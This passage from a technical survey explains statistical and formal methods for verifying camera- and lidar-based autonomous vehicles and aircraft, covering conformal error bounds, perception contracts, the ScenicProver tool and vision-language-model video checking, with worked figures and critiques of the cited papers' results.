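| 46 | 21 | 4 |
| 43.5 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
| 47 | 21 | 5 |

The estimated robustness is 2.5, the smallest margin. Suppose that in 95% of runs, the distance is never off by more than 1 metre and the speed is never off by more than 0.5 metres per second. Two separate 95% bounds would guarantee only that both hold together in 90% of runs. If both numbers can be off by d, the margin can be off by 3d, so L is 3. Setting d = 1 covers both errors but treats the speed as if it could be off by 1. The true robustness could then be as low as −0.5, so the run does not pass. Using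 each error's own bound, the margin can be off by at most 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the true robustness is at least 0.5 and the run passes.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, call this the indirect method. Their example of a suitable quantity is the distance between two objects minus 0.5, which they give a Lipschitz constant of one. That constant is correct if one of the positions is exact, but if each can be off by d, the distance can be off by 2d.

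The direct method bounds the error in the robustness without first bounding the state errors. For every calibration run, the engineers compute the robustness once from the estimates and once from the true values, and apply the quantile rule to the difference. If the estimated robustness is at most 0.8 too high in 95% of runs, the lower bound on the true robustness in the example rises from 0.5 to 1.7. The direct error bound is usually smaller because only errors near the closest approach affect the robustness, overestimates of the distance and the speed partly cancel, and the bound only has to cover overestimates of the robustness.

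The advantage of the indirect method is that one bound on the state works for every formula at once, while a direct bound applies to only one formula. Engineers can reuse saved calibration runs to calculate a direct bound for another formula, but if they rely on several direct bounds together, they have to divide α among them.

Lindemann and Qin's experiments apply the same calculation to forecasts of future states instead of perception. In a simulator, an F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. The indirect method divides 0.05 by 200, so it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, and the researchers collected 5,680. Among 100 test runs, neither method passed a run that went too low, and the direct method gave less pessimistic scores. In a second experiment, a self-driving car had to stay near the centre of its lane. Its simulator runs in real time, so the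 researchers had only 200 calibration runs and could use only the direct method. Under each of two controllers, the bound on the robustness error held in 95 of 100 test runs. Under one controller, one run passed and then violated the requirement.

### False passes among the runs that pass

A false pass like this can happen only if the estimated robustness exceeds the true one by more than the bound, which it does in at most a share α of all runs. Hence

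> P(a run passes and is false) ≤ α, but P(a run is false, given that it passes) ≤ α / P(a run passes).

With α = 0.05, up to 50 of every 1,000 runs can be false passes on average. How bad this is depends on how many runs pass:

| Runs that pass, out of 1,000 | Largest possible share of false passes among them |
|---|---|
| 900 | 5.6% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 50 | 100% |

The delivery robot's accepted logs had the same problem, since half of them could be false even though the labeller got 99% of runs right. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns more generally that coverage can be far below the nominal rate among cases selected by a rule.

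That book's remedy is to calibrate only on cases that the same rule would have picked. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) calls the resulting guarantee selection-conditional coverage. In the driving example, the engineers might decide in advance to consider only runs with an estimated robustness above 3 metres. They would then apply the quantile rule only to calibration runs that also scored above 3. A new run that scores above 3 is exchangeable with these, so the bound holds for at least 95% of such runs. If the bound is 3 metres or less, every run above the threshold can pass. This method requires more data, because 19 calibration runs now have to score above the threshold. If one run in ten does so, the engineers need about 190 runs.

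### Monitoring a crossroad and real traffic

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a monitor whose only input is images. At each moment, the monitor estimates the robustness of a requirement over the last few steps, subtracts a conformal bound, and reports "safe" if the result is positive and "uncertain" if not. One test uses a simulated robot that crosses the paths of three pedestrians, filmed from above. The other uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, redrawn as small overhead images. Each test used about 1,000 calibration runs, with α set to 0.10.

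The researchers compared two versions of the monitor. The "rolling" version estimates seven current quantities, such as the margin in front of the robot, stores them, and calculates the robustness from the stored values. Its bound has to cover the error at every past step that the formula covers. The "semantic" version trains the network to estimate the combined quantity directly, such as the smallest front margin over the last 16 steps, so its bound only has to cover the error in one estimate. The table gives the results on the crossroad for "the front margin has always been positive", which was true at almost every moment.

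| Steps the formula looks back | Rolling: bound | Rolling: reported safe | Semantic: bound | Semantic: reported safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

Over short periods, where the calibration is done makes little difference. Over 16 steps, the rolling bound is four times larger, because the largest of 17 errors is usually much larger than the error in one combined estimate.

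All these bounds are for one randomly chosen moment in a run. With α = 0.10, the estimate could be too high at a tenth of the moments in every single run. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated on the worst moment of each run, so that all the bounds in a run hold together with probability 90%. The semantic bound for 16 steps then rose from 0.56 to 5.61, and the share of moments that the monitor could report as safe fell from 87.4% to 36.5%. In return, this stronger version gave no false report of safety in any of the tests. (The paper states that the rolling monitor is better under the stronger guarantee in both settings, but its own results show this only for the Waymo data.)

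The Waymo results also show how much a marginal guarantee can differ from the figure a passenger would care about. The next table covers two of the paper's safety-critical conditions, p_s and p_τ, over the last four steps. The baseline is an older kind of monitor that bounds each stored estimate separately and divides α among the bounds.

| Condition and monitor | Moments truly safe | Moments reported safe | False reports, as a share of all moments | False reports, as a share of "safe" reports | Unsafe moments reported safe |
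|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_s, semantic | 96% | 85.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 31.9% |
| p_τ, semantic | 62% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| p_τ, baseline | 62% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 24.1% | 0.1% |

Every monitor in the table is well within its 10% limit on false reports, yet the semantic monitor reports almost a third of the unsafe moments for p_s as safe. Unsafe moments make up only 4% of the total, so the monitor could report all of them as safe and still satisfy the guarantee. The baseline is so conservative about p_τ that it gives only a few dozen "safe" reports in the whole test set, and about a quarter of those are false.

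### Errors that depend on where the car is

A monitor judges a run that is already under way. To predict what a car will do before anyone deploys it, engineers also have to work out how perception errors change its path. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, separate what they know about the car from what they don't:

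> next state = f(state, control)
>
> estimate = g(state) + error
>
> control = h(estimate).

How the car moves (f), which quantity the network should estimate (g) and how the controller responds (h) are all known. The camera and the network affect the model only through the perception error. Given a bound on this error, reachability analysis can compute a set for each step that contains every state the car could be in. If none of these sets touches a hazard, "always not hazard" holds in every run whose errors stay within the bound. If one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal, "eventually goal" also holds in every such run. If the error bound holds for whole runs with probability at least 95%, specifications verified this way also hold with probability at least 95%.

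The size of the bound matters more here than for a monitor. A larger bound allows a wider range of steering commands, which makes the next set larger, and this growth accumulates with each step. Letting the bounds vary with time can keep them small, and Cleaveland, Lee and others published an optimised method for this in 2024. Geng and colleagues argue that errors often depend more on the state than on time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed, and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with lasers) gets misleading reflections from certain angles.

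They therefore divide the possible states into M regions and give each its own bound. A run's score for a region is the largest error while the car was in it, and the quantile rule uses the scores of all calibration runs that visited the region. Each region i gets a failure probability α_i. If these add up to α, all M bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α.

This is the union bound again, but over a few regions instead of every time step. With seven regions and α = 0.05 divided equally among them, each region needs at least 139 calibration runs. Separate bounds for the 90 time steps of the mountain car study would have needed 1,799 runs, more than the 1,500 available for this purpose.

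### Choosing the regions

A good division puts the large errors into regions that the car seldom visits or reaches late. Geng and colleagues measure this with a loss:

> loss = sum, over all recorded states, of γ^t × w_i × η_i.

Here t is the time step of the recorded state, i is the region it belongs to, η_i is that region's error bound, and w_i is the number of recorded states in the region. With γ = 0.9, the setting for the mountain car, a state at step 20 counts about an eighth as much as one at the start, because early errors have longer to grow. Regions with more recorded states contribute more terms to the sum, and each of those terms has a larger weight.

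The loss can jump when a boundary moves past a single data point, so methods that follow a slope downhill do not work. The researchers use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random change. Each candidate is a set of straight cuts that divide the states into boxes, together with a failure probability for each box. The algorithm works as follows:

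1. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts and divides α equally among the boxes.
2. It computes the loss of every candidate and keeps the better half.
3. It fills the other half with new candidates. Each takes some cuts and probabilities from one survivor and some from another, and the algorithm then alters a few at random.
4. It removes duplicate cuts and rescales the probabilities so that they still add up to α.
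5. It repeats this for 100 generations and returns the best candidate.

Geng and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to calculate the final bounds. If they used the same runs for both, the algorithm would tend to choose cuts that happened to suit those runs, and the bounds would be too small for new runs.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gave every region the same failure probability. Varying the probability between regions can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the errors in one region are steady, with a bound of 0.010 at a failure probability of 2.5% and 0.011 at 1%. In a second, erratic region, a few errors are very large, and the bound is 0.10 at 2.5% but 0.05 at 4%. Changing the failure probabilities from 2.5% each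 to 1% in the steady region and 4% in the erratic one halves the erratic region's bound and raises the steady region's by only 0.001. The total risk is still 5%, but more of it now falls in the erratic region.

### Splitting and merging reachable sets

The researchers compute the reachable sets with Verisig, a tool some of them developed. It represents each set by a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error. At every step, Verisig widens the estimate by the bound for the region the car is in.

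When a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, different bounds apply to its two parts, and the tool has to follow each part separately. The racing car's controller causes many more of these splits because it steers either fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of its estimate. Whenever the possible estimates include zero, the car could steer either way, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

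But many branches overlap, so following all of them repeats a lot of work. When there are more than B branches, the new algorithm sorts them into B groups by the positions of their centres. It replaces each group with a single set, made from the average of the group's polynomials and an interval wide enough to cover every member. The new set contains every state in the old ones, so the guarantee still holds, but it also contains some states the car could not reach. The table shows the effect for the racing car.

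| Most branches allowed | Computing time (hours) | Closest possible approach to a wall (cm) | Total area of reachable sets (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 | 9.0 | 3.89 |
| 50 | 74 | 19.9 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 109 | 21.0 | 2.61 |
| 300 | 213 | 21.0 | 2.46 |
| 500 | 336 | 21.0 | 2.45 |

Using more than 100 branches takes longer but does not improve the distance to the wall. The car comes closest just after the corner, a little more than halfway through the run, and most of the branching happens later.

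### The mountain car

The mountain car's network estimates its position from a grey image. Geng and colleagues trained it on clear images with different levels of contrast, then blurred the images in the test runs, which made the error much larger at some positions than at others. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 2,000 for testing, 500 to choose the regions, and 1,500 to calculate the bounds. The runs used for the bounds contain the same blur as the test runs, so the 95% guarantee applies to blurred images of this kind even though none were in the training data.

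| Method | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 |
| 3 regions | 6.02 | 96.1% | 100 |
| 4 regions | 5.25 | 95.2% | 111 |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 94.8% | 283 |
| Bounds that vary with time (best result) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |

With seven regions, the sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the computation took almost six times as long. With only two or three regions, the sets were larger than with those bounds. Letting the algorithm allocate the failure probabilities reduced the total width by less than 4% in every case, and not at all with seven regions. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the regions, which were already in the earlier version.

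Some of the coverage figures are slightly below 95%, which is consistent with the guarantee because it applies to the average coverage over possible calibration sets. With 1,500 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs, a difference of one percentage point is within normal variation.

### The racing car

The second study simulates a one-tenth-scale car turning a corner between walls. A network uses 21 lidar distances to estimate the car's distance from its intended path and its heading error. A particle filter then refines the estimate by tracking thousands of guesses about the car's position and giving more weight to those that fit the readings. Each run lasts 50 steps, or five seconds. The errors are largest near the corner, so the researchers divided the track into regions.

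| Method | Total area of reachable sets (m²) | Closest possible approach to a wall (cm) | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 2.596 | 16.55 | 97.1% | 226 |
| 8 regions | 2.469 | 21.12 | 97.4% | 211 |
| 9 regions | 2.456 | 20.95 | 97.5% | 213 |
| Time-based, 200 runs for tuning | 2.469 | 19.82 | 94.6% | 196 |
| Time-based, 300 runs for tuning | 2.479 | 19.99 | 94.7% | 198 |

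For the racing car, the best region-based reachable set is only 0.5% smaller than the best time-based one, although Geng and colleagues describe their sets as significantly smaller in both studies. The guaranteed distance from the wall increases by about a centimetre. The gains are probably small because every car takes the same corner with the same throttle setting, so time is already a good guide to the car's position. The region-based bounds also covered about 97.5% of test runs when 95% would have been enough, which the researchers attribute to the union bound. A less conservative way of combining the regions could make the sets smaller.

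The guarantee also allows the bounds to fail in 5% of runs, which weakens the result. If none of the 2,000 test runs hit a wall, we could conclude by counting them, with 95% confidence, that the car crashes in at most 0.15% of runs. Lowering α makes the comparison worse for the conformal bounds. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, nine equal regions would each need at least 89,999 calibration runs, while about 30,000 runs without a crash would be enough to establish the same figure by counting.

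The reachable sets are more useful than a count of successful runs when the requirement changes. If the car must now stay at least 10 centimetres from the wall, the existing sets show that it will do so in at least 95% of runs. They also show where the margin is smallest, which a count would not.

### Changing the controller

Engineers cannot reuse these conformal bounds if they change the controller. The underwater vehicle's error rates and the braking car's intervals describe single readings in a given state, so they can stay valid when another part of the system changes. A region's conformal bound, however, covers the largest error during a whole visit. If a new controller slows the car so that it spends twice as long near the corner, the car takes twice as many readings there. The largest error will then tend to be greater, so the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

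The same difficulty arises when designers use an error bound to make a controller more cautious. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues point out that the new controller changes the car's path and therefore the errors, so the bound that went into the design may no longer be valid. One solution they describe is to calibrate at fixed states. The engineers place the car at each point of a fine grid, take many readings there and calculate a bound for that point, so the controller plays no part. For a state between grid points they use

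> error bound = largest bound on the grid + (L_sensor × L_estimator + 1) × grid spacing.

L_sensor limits how fast the reading can change as the car moves, and L_estimator limits how fast the estimate can change with the reading. Both are hard to establish for the racing car because, as Geng and colleagues note, a small change in its position can change the lidar scan dramatically. The grid bound also applies to one reading at a time, so a guarantee for a 50-step run would again require dividing α by 50.

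## A driving system split by contracts: what perception promises and what the rest needs

An engineer who replaces one component would like to recheck only that component and keep the evidence for the others. This requires a precise statement of what each component needs and what it delivers, such as an assume-guarantee contract. The contract is a pair (A, G), where A is a condition on the component's inputs and surroundings and G is a condition on its behaviour. The component must satisfy G in every run where A holds. The idea is older than learned perception, and *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) added probabilities so that engineers could calculate a system's reliability from its modules.

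### Combining two contracts

Suppose a car has one contract for perception and one for everything else. If A holds, perception keeps the error in its distance estimate within a bound for the whole run, with probability at least 1 − α. If the error stays within that bound, the rest of the car satisfies the formula. A run can then violate the formula only if A fails, or if A holds and perception exceeds the bound anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives

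> P(run satisfies the formula) ≥ 1 − α − P(A fails).

Let A be "no fog or heavy rain", and suppose the distance error stays below 0.5 metres in 98% of drives where A holds. If 5% of drives have fog or heavy rain, at least 93% of all drives satisfy the formula. In a place where 30% of drives have such weather, the same camera and proof guarantee only 68%. Both bounds count every drive in fog or heavy rain as violating the formula, because the contract gives no guarantee for those drives.

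Conformal prediction can provide the bound in the perception contract. Waite and colleagues describe their bounds as an "interface" between perception and verification. But a conformal bound on whole runs depends on the controller, so A would also have to specify the controller.

### Emergency braking in ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this bookkeeping for larger systems. Engineers describe the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for generating random driving scenes, and write a contract for each component. The contracts use a finite-trace version of LTL whose basic statements can be almost any Scenic expression and can compare a value with its value at the next step. One contract for the braking software requires, in effect, that whenever the next distance reading is too short, the next throttle command is full braking.

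The tool accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets its contract:

- **Tests.** It simulates random runs, counts how many satisfy the contract, and computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at a chosen confidence level.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof for the proof checker Lean 4. If Lean accepts it, the contract holds with probability 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence level, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet, and the tool takes them as given.

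If two contracts hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This is the union bound again, so it remains valid even if wet weather affects the camera and the brakes at the same time. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which does require independent evidence. Assuming independence makes little difference, because two levels of 99.9% give 99.8% with or without it, to the precision that Vin and colleagues report.

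In their main case study, a car follows another and must always stay more than 5 metres behind it. The following car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees anything about the camera, but when both other guarantees apply, the median is still within 0.1 metres of the truth, because it is either the radar or laser reading or lies between them.

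These favourable conditions make up about 35% of the simulated scenes. For the rest, Vin and colleagues tested the perception system in simulation. They proved in Lean that the software brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is perfect and that full braking slows the car as expected with probability 99%. A final Lean proof shows that these contracts imply that the car stays more than 5 metres from the one in front.

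The tool prints the whole argument as a tree. Under each contract it lists the proof, assumption or test that supports it. For tests, it also gives the scenario file, the number of runs and the number of violations. A regulator can see that the figure for the brakes is an assumption and that the figure for perception comes partly from tests. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. For a second case study, the coding agent Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Using Claude Code doesn't weaken the result, because the tool generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs.

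### Eight hours of simulation

Vin and colleagues compared this argument with one based on testing perception in all conditions without using the manufacturers' guarantees. Each argument had eight hours of simulation. The table leaves out runs that the tool rejected.

| | All conditions tested | Favourable conditions assumed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
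| Runs in which perception broke its contract | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for keeping the distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is one percentage point below the row above it because it includes the 99% figure for the brakes. With the sensor guarantees, 15 minutes of simulation gave a better bound than eight hours without them.

However, the two columns are hard to reconcile. Both give a lower bound on the same probability, that the distance estimate stays within 0.1 metres throughout a run, and the tests used the same scenario file. If this probability were 95.59% or more, we would expect at most about 158 violations in the first column's 3,594 runs. There were 220, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. The simulated sensors may sometimes break their guarantees in the conditions where they are assumed to hold, though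 this would have to happen in roughly 7% of those runs to account for the gap. Or the two sets of tests may not have covered the conditions they were supposed to. Either would make the 94.59% unreliable, and until someone explains the gap, 91.55% is the safer figure to use.

Both figures are also pessimistic in that a run counts as a failure if the estimate is ever off by more than 0.1 metres, even when the car in front is far away and the error makes no difference.

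The second case study is a drone flying along a wall in wind. The drone met its specification in every simulated run, so the lower bound on its probability of success, at 99.9% confidence, is 0.001^(1/n) for n passes. Testing the whole drone gave 1,752 passes and a bound of 99.61%. With the sensor and flight-control assumptions, 1,738 simulated passes and 1,980 assumed ones gave a bound of 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate fell by about half because slightly more than half of the scenes were assumed to be safe.

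All of this applies to the simulator. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Runs that satisfy a contract by default

In ScenicProver, a run satisfies a contract if "A implies G" is true of it, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A run in which A is false therefore satisfies the contract whether or not G is true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If A is false in every run, the contract is satisfied with probability 1, but this result gives no information about whether G holds.

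The car's contract has several assumptions of this kind. Neither car ever goes faster than 5.4 metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour), the following car starts from rest, and neither car loses more than 0.9 metres per second of speed in one step. If the car in front hits a wall at full speed and stops dead, the last assumption is false, so the run satisfies the contract even if the second car then hits the first. To get the probability that the car really keeps its distance, one has to subtract the probability that an assumption fails:

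> P(G holds) ≥ P(run satisfies the contract) − P(A fails).

If one real drive in ten broke an assumption, the 94.59% would fall to 84.59%.

Vacuous runs can also hide a high failure rate among the runs where the assumption holds. Suppose 95% of runs satisfy a contract, but its assumption holds in only 10%. The 5% that fail must all be among that 10%, so the component fails in half of the runs where it is supposed to work. A test report should therefore state how often the assumption held. ScenicProver separately lists runs that violated an assumption, and it found none for the car. But the simulations tested the perception contract, which doesn't mention the speed limits, so this count doesn't cover them.

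*CUBICS* (2026) proposes tracking assumptions after deployment. Each contract contains a belief about which situation the component is in and, for each situation, a belief that the guarantee holds there. Observations from the field update these beliefs. So far the method has been evaluated only on single components, and combining the contracts of several components is left for future work.

### Working backwards from safety

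The car's perception contract started from what the sensors could do, but a contract can also start from what the rest of the system needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does this for the TaxiNet aircraft. It removes the camera and the network from the model and lets the position estimates take any value. An algorithm then rules out every sequence of estimates that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still makes the system safe. A network satisfies this condition exactly when the system that uses it is safe.

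The smallest version of the model has three position bands and three headings, so it has nine possible estimates. The controller turns each estimate into a command: left, right or straight on. An error that doesn't change the command has no effect, and some changes of command are harmless too. From the centre of the taxiway, heading straight, the aircraft can safely follow any command once. If it is in the right-hand band and heading further right, only a left turn is safe.

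The paper's code includes the network's error rates on Boeing's images. The last two columns of the next table combine these rates with the safe estimates for each state, again treating errors in position and heading as independent.

| True position and heading | Safe estimates (of nine) | Estimate exactly right | Estimate safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Right, straight | 6 | 41% | 88% |
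| Left, straight | 6 | 22% | 99% |
| Right, heading right | 3 | 31% | 74% |
| Left, heading left | 3 | 31% | 97% |

An overall accuracy figure would not show how the network's accuracy and safety vary by state. In the last two rows the network is equally accurate, but it gives an unsafe estimate 26% of the time in one and 3% in the other. The state where it is least accurate is one of the safest.

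The table shows that TaxiNet doesn't always satisfy the assumption, so the paper uses the assumption as a run-time monitor, which aborts as soon as an estimate would violate it. The paper proves that the model with this monitor never enters an unsafe state, and PRISM confirmed the result. However, the aircraft keeps stopping. The error rates above give about an 8% chance of an abort by the second estimate, and the paper reports that this chance tends towards 1 over longer runs, more slowly for a more accurate network.

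The monitor can guarantee safety even though it receives only the estimates and not the true position, because the aircraft in the model starts from a known state and responds to every command in exactly one way. The commands alone therefore determine where the aircraft is. The monitor tracks it by dead reckoning, using one state for each of the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. A gust of wind or a slipping wheel would put the real aircraft somewhere else, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

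### Learning which errors a controller tolerates

The weakest assumption is easy to compute for a few position bands but can be very complicated for continuous quantities. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, look for a simpler condition that is strong enough to ensure safety and that a given network usually meets. Their perception contract is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true value and an estimate that the controller can safely act on.

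"Safely" here refers to an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out every unsafe state, and continues to hold after each step if perception is perfect. An estimate is acceptable if acting on it preserves the invariant. For a car that has to stay in its lane, the first invariant required, roughly, that the car never get further from the centre line or less well aligned with it. This was too strict because, when the car is almost on the centre line, a tiny error in its estimated position can put it on the wrong side of the line and make it steer away. Astorga and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement for cars that are already close to the centre line and well aligned with it.

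The method learns the contract in a loop. A decision-tree learner proposes a condition that includes all the acceptable pairs from a set of training images. An optimisation program then searches for a pair that meets the condition but would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner proposes a new condition that excludes it. The lane-keeping study used 24,144 images and divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. With the relaxed invariant and a range of speeds, the method found a contract in every region.

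The main theorem says that if the network's estimates always satisfy the contract, and the model of the surroundings covers everything the real surroundings can do, the car is safe. Astorga and colleagues are clear that the first condition cannot be proved, because nobody can define which images correspond to which true position. It has to be tested. (The contracts themselves are not always fully proved either. When the optimisation program returned only false counterexamples because of rounding, the researchers accepted the contract.)

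They tested the contracts on 800 new simulated drives. The contract and the invariant agreed on 99.9% of estimates in regions where every training image had been safe, and on 88.6% in the other regions. These figures measure how well the contract separates safe estimates from unsafe ones, not the probability that the car stays in its lane.

A contract can also catch errors that are harmless when they occur. In one image, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road, and the car failed to steer back to the right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speeds. The contract has to hold at every speed in the model, so it rejects the estimate even at low speed.

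### Landing an aircraft with an imperfect contract

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also learn from data, but their method can restrict the environmental conditions it considers. Their main example is an aircraft that lands using a camera. They fit a range of likely estimates for each true position and compute every path the aircraft could take if all its estimates stay in range. If some path leaves the safe corridor, the algorithm excludes the lighting conditions with the worst errors and tries again.

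After 12 rounds it had a set of lighting conditions in which every computed path was safe. The excluded conditions made sense, because the camera did badly in very dim light, in very bright light, and in normal light when sun glare hid the runway markings. The aircraft left the corridor in eight of 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions and in none of 30 under permitted ones.

The proof, however, requires every estimate to be in range. The researchers aimed for only 90%, and measured 92.4% over 40,000 samples. A landing involves about 1,000 readings, so the T × e bound guarantees nothing at this error rate. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of readings were in range, so the average landing had about 14 readings that violated the contract and still succeeded. The contract is therefore sufficient for safety but far from necessary. The best statistical evidence that the aircraft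 lands safely is the 30 landings, which show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 90%.

### Correcting the estimate at run time

A perception contract needs the true state, so a moving car cannot check its own estimates against one. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn the contract around. Given an estimate, they ask which true states could have produced it, then have the controller act as if the car were in the most dangerous of these. If the camera reports a gap of 30 metres and the real gap could be anywhere from 18 to 35, the controller responds to 18. (The paper appeared online in September 2026, but the work is probably older, since its detector, YOLOv8, dates from 2023.)

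The paper proves that the car stays safe if the set of possible states always includes the true one, and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition is reasonable for braking but can fail for steering. A sharp right turn may save a car at the left edge of its lane but would send a car at the right edge out of it, even though both positions are equally dangerous by the paper's example measure, distance from the lane centre.

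The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller in a driving simulator. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only nine with the camera, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average driving time by 2.8%. A neural network had learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 examples, and on test data these sets included the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to cases where the set did not include the true state.

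### Does a contract reduce the uncertainty?

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove the controller's half of the argument by moving all the uncertainty into one statement about perception that nobody can prove. Peper and colleagues describe a fundamental gap between assume-guarantee proofs and whether the assumptions hold in a deployed system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) supports contracts for learned components but describes them as documentation of assumptions and intended properties, not as guarantees in themselves.

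The results above show that writing a contract does not make the camera any better. Vin and colleagues' bound improved by three percentage points because they assumed that two sensors work as specified, but their own tests cast doubt on that assumption. In Miao and colleagues' study, the theorem held wherever its condition was met, and the car failed in the other cases.

A guarantee requires only that the labeller avoid harmful errors, and a contract identifies which errors those are. When the aircraft is at the left edge and heading left, the network's estimate is wrong 69% of the time but unsafe only 3% of the time. Using 3% instead of 69% in the calculation gives a much stronger guarantee for the same network and images. This reduces the uncertainty about the system, although the uncertainty about the label is unchanged.

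This gain depends on the model of the controller and the vehicle, because that model determines which errors count as harmful. If the real aircraft turns more sharply than the modelled one, some of the errors in the 66% that seemed harmless may be harmful. The 3% is still a measured rate, so unrepresentative images and repeated errors can affect it as they can any confusion matrix.

Contracts are most clearly useful for deciding what to fix. The 26% of unsafe estimates on the right-hand side of the taxiway is a much more specific target for new training images than the network's overall accuracy. Boeing is also using the conditions derived from the weakest assumption to help write its requirements for the network. Zheng and colleagues add that a perception component should be able to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so the rest of the system can slow down or stop instead of acting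 on a guess.

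## A video checked by a vision-language model: labels without a known error rate

In most of the cases so far, engineers had test data for the propositions in their specification, such as the 11,108 taxiway images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, can label almost any proposition someone can put into words, including ones for which nobody has collected true labels. It also gives a probability for each answer, but that probability is not a measured error rate like those used in the earlier calculations.

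*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuS-V, a method for judging videos made by text-to-video models. NeuS-V turns the prompt into a temporal formula, asks a vision-language model about each part of the video, and computes the probability that the video satisfies the formula. For the prompt "a dog barking until someone throws a ball", the propositions are "dog barking" and "someone throws a ball", and the formula joins them with "until".

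The method grew out of a search tool for long videos that works on the same principle, described in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024). *NeuS-QA* (2025) and *RT-NeuS* (2026) use it to find the part of a long video that answers a question.

### Errors in the formula

In NeuS-V, the language models GPT-4o and o1-preview write four formulas for each prompt, covering the objects, their positions, their actions and the prompt as a whole. No labeller can correct a mistake in these formulas. In one of Sharan and colleagues' examples, the position formula for the barking dog requires a clock on a mantelpiece, with a fireplace beneath it, throughout the video. Even with a perfect labeller, almost every good video of the dog would fail.

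Other mistakes are harder to spot. *RT-NeuS* has an example about a man who finds tree branches, strips off the bark and then uses them. Its formula is "(eventually finds and eventually strips) until uses". A video that opens with the man using the branches satisfies this formula even if he never finds or strips any, because "until" is satisfied whenever its second condition holds at the first step.

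*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) apply conformal prediction to the translation from natural language to temporal logic. Their guarantees cover the formula but not the labels, so a designer who relies on both the formula and the labels has to add their failure probabilities.

### From a yes or no to a probability

NeuS-V divides the video into windows of three frames. For each window and each proposition, it prompts InternVL2-8B, a fairly small model from 2024, to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the proposition is present. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the confidence in an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a "no", one has to subtract the confidence from 1 to get a probability that the proposition is true.

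The model's confidence describes how strongly it favours one word over another, whereas an error rate is the share of some population of frames that the model gets wrong. The confidence is computed without the true label, so a model could be wrong every time it gives an answer a confidence of 0.99. Confidences give error rates only if they are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers with confidence 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. Checking calibration requires true labels.

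Sharan and colleagues used 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions from a public data set, COCO Captions. They made the false pairs by giving a photograph the caption of a different one. They then tried every possible confidence threshold and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. Choi and colleagues' earlier tool uses two thresholds and a curve between them:

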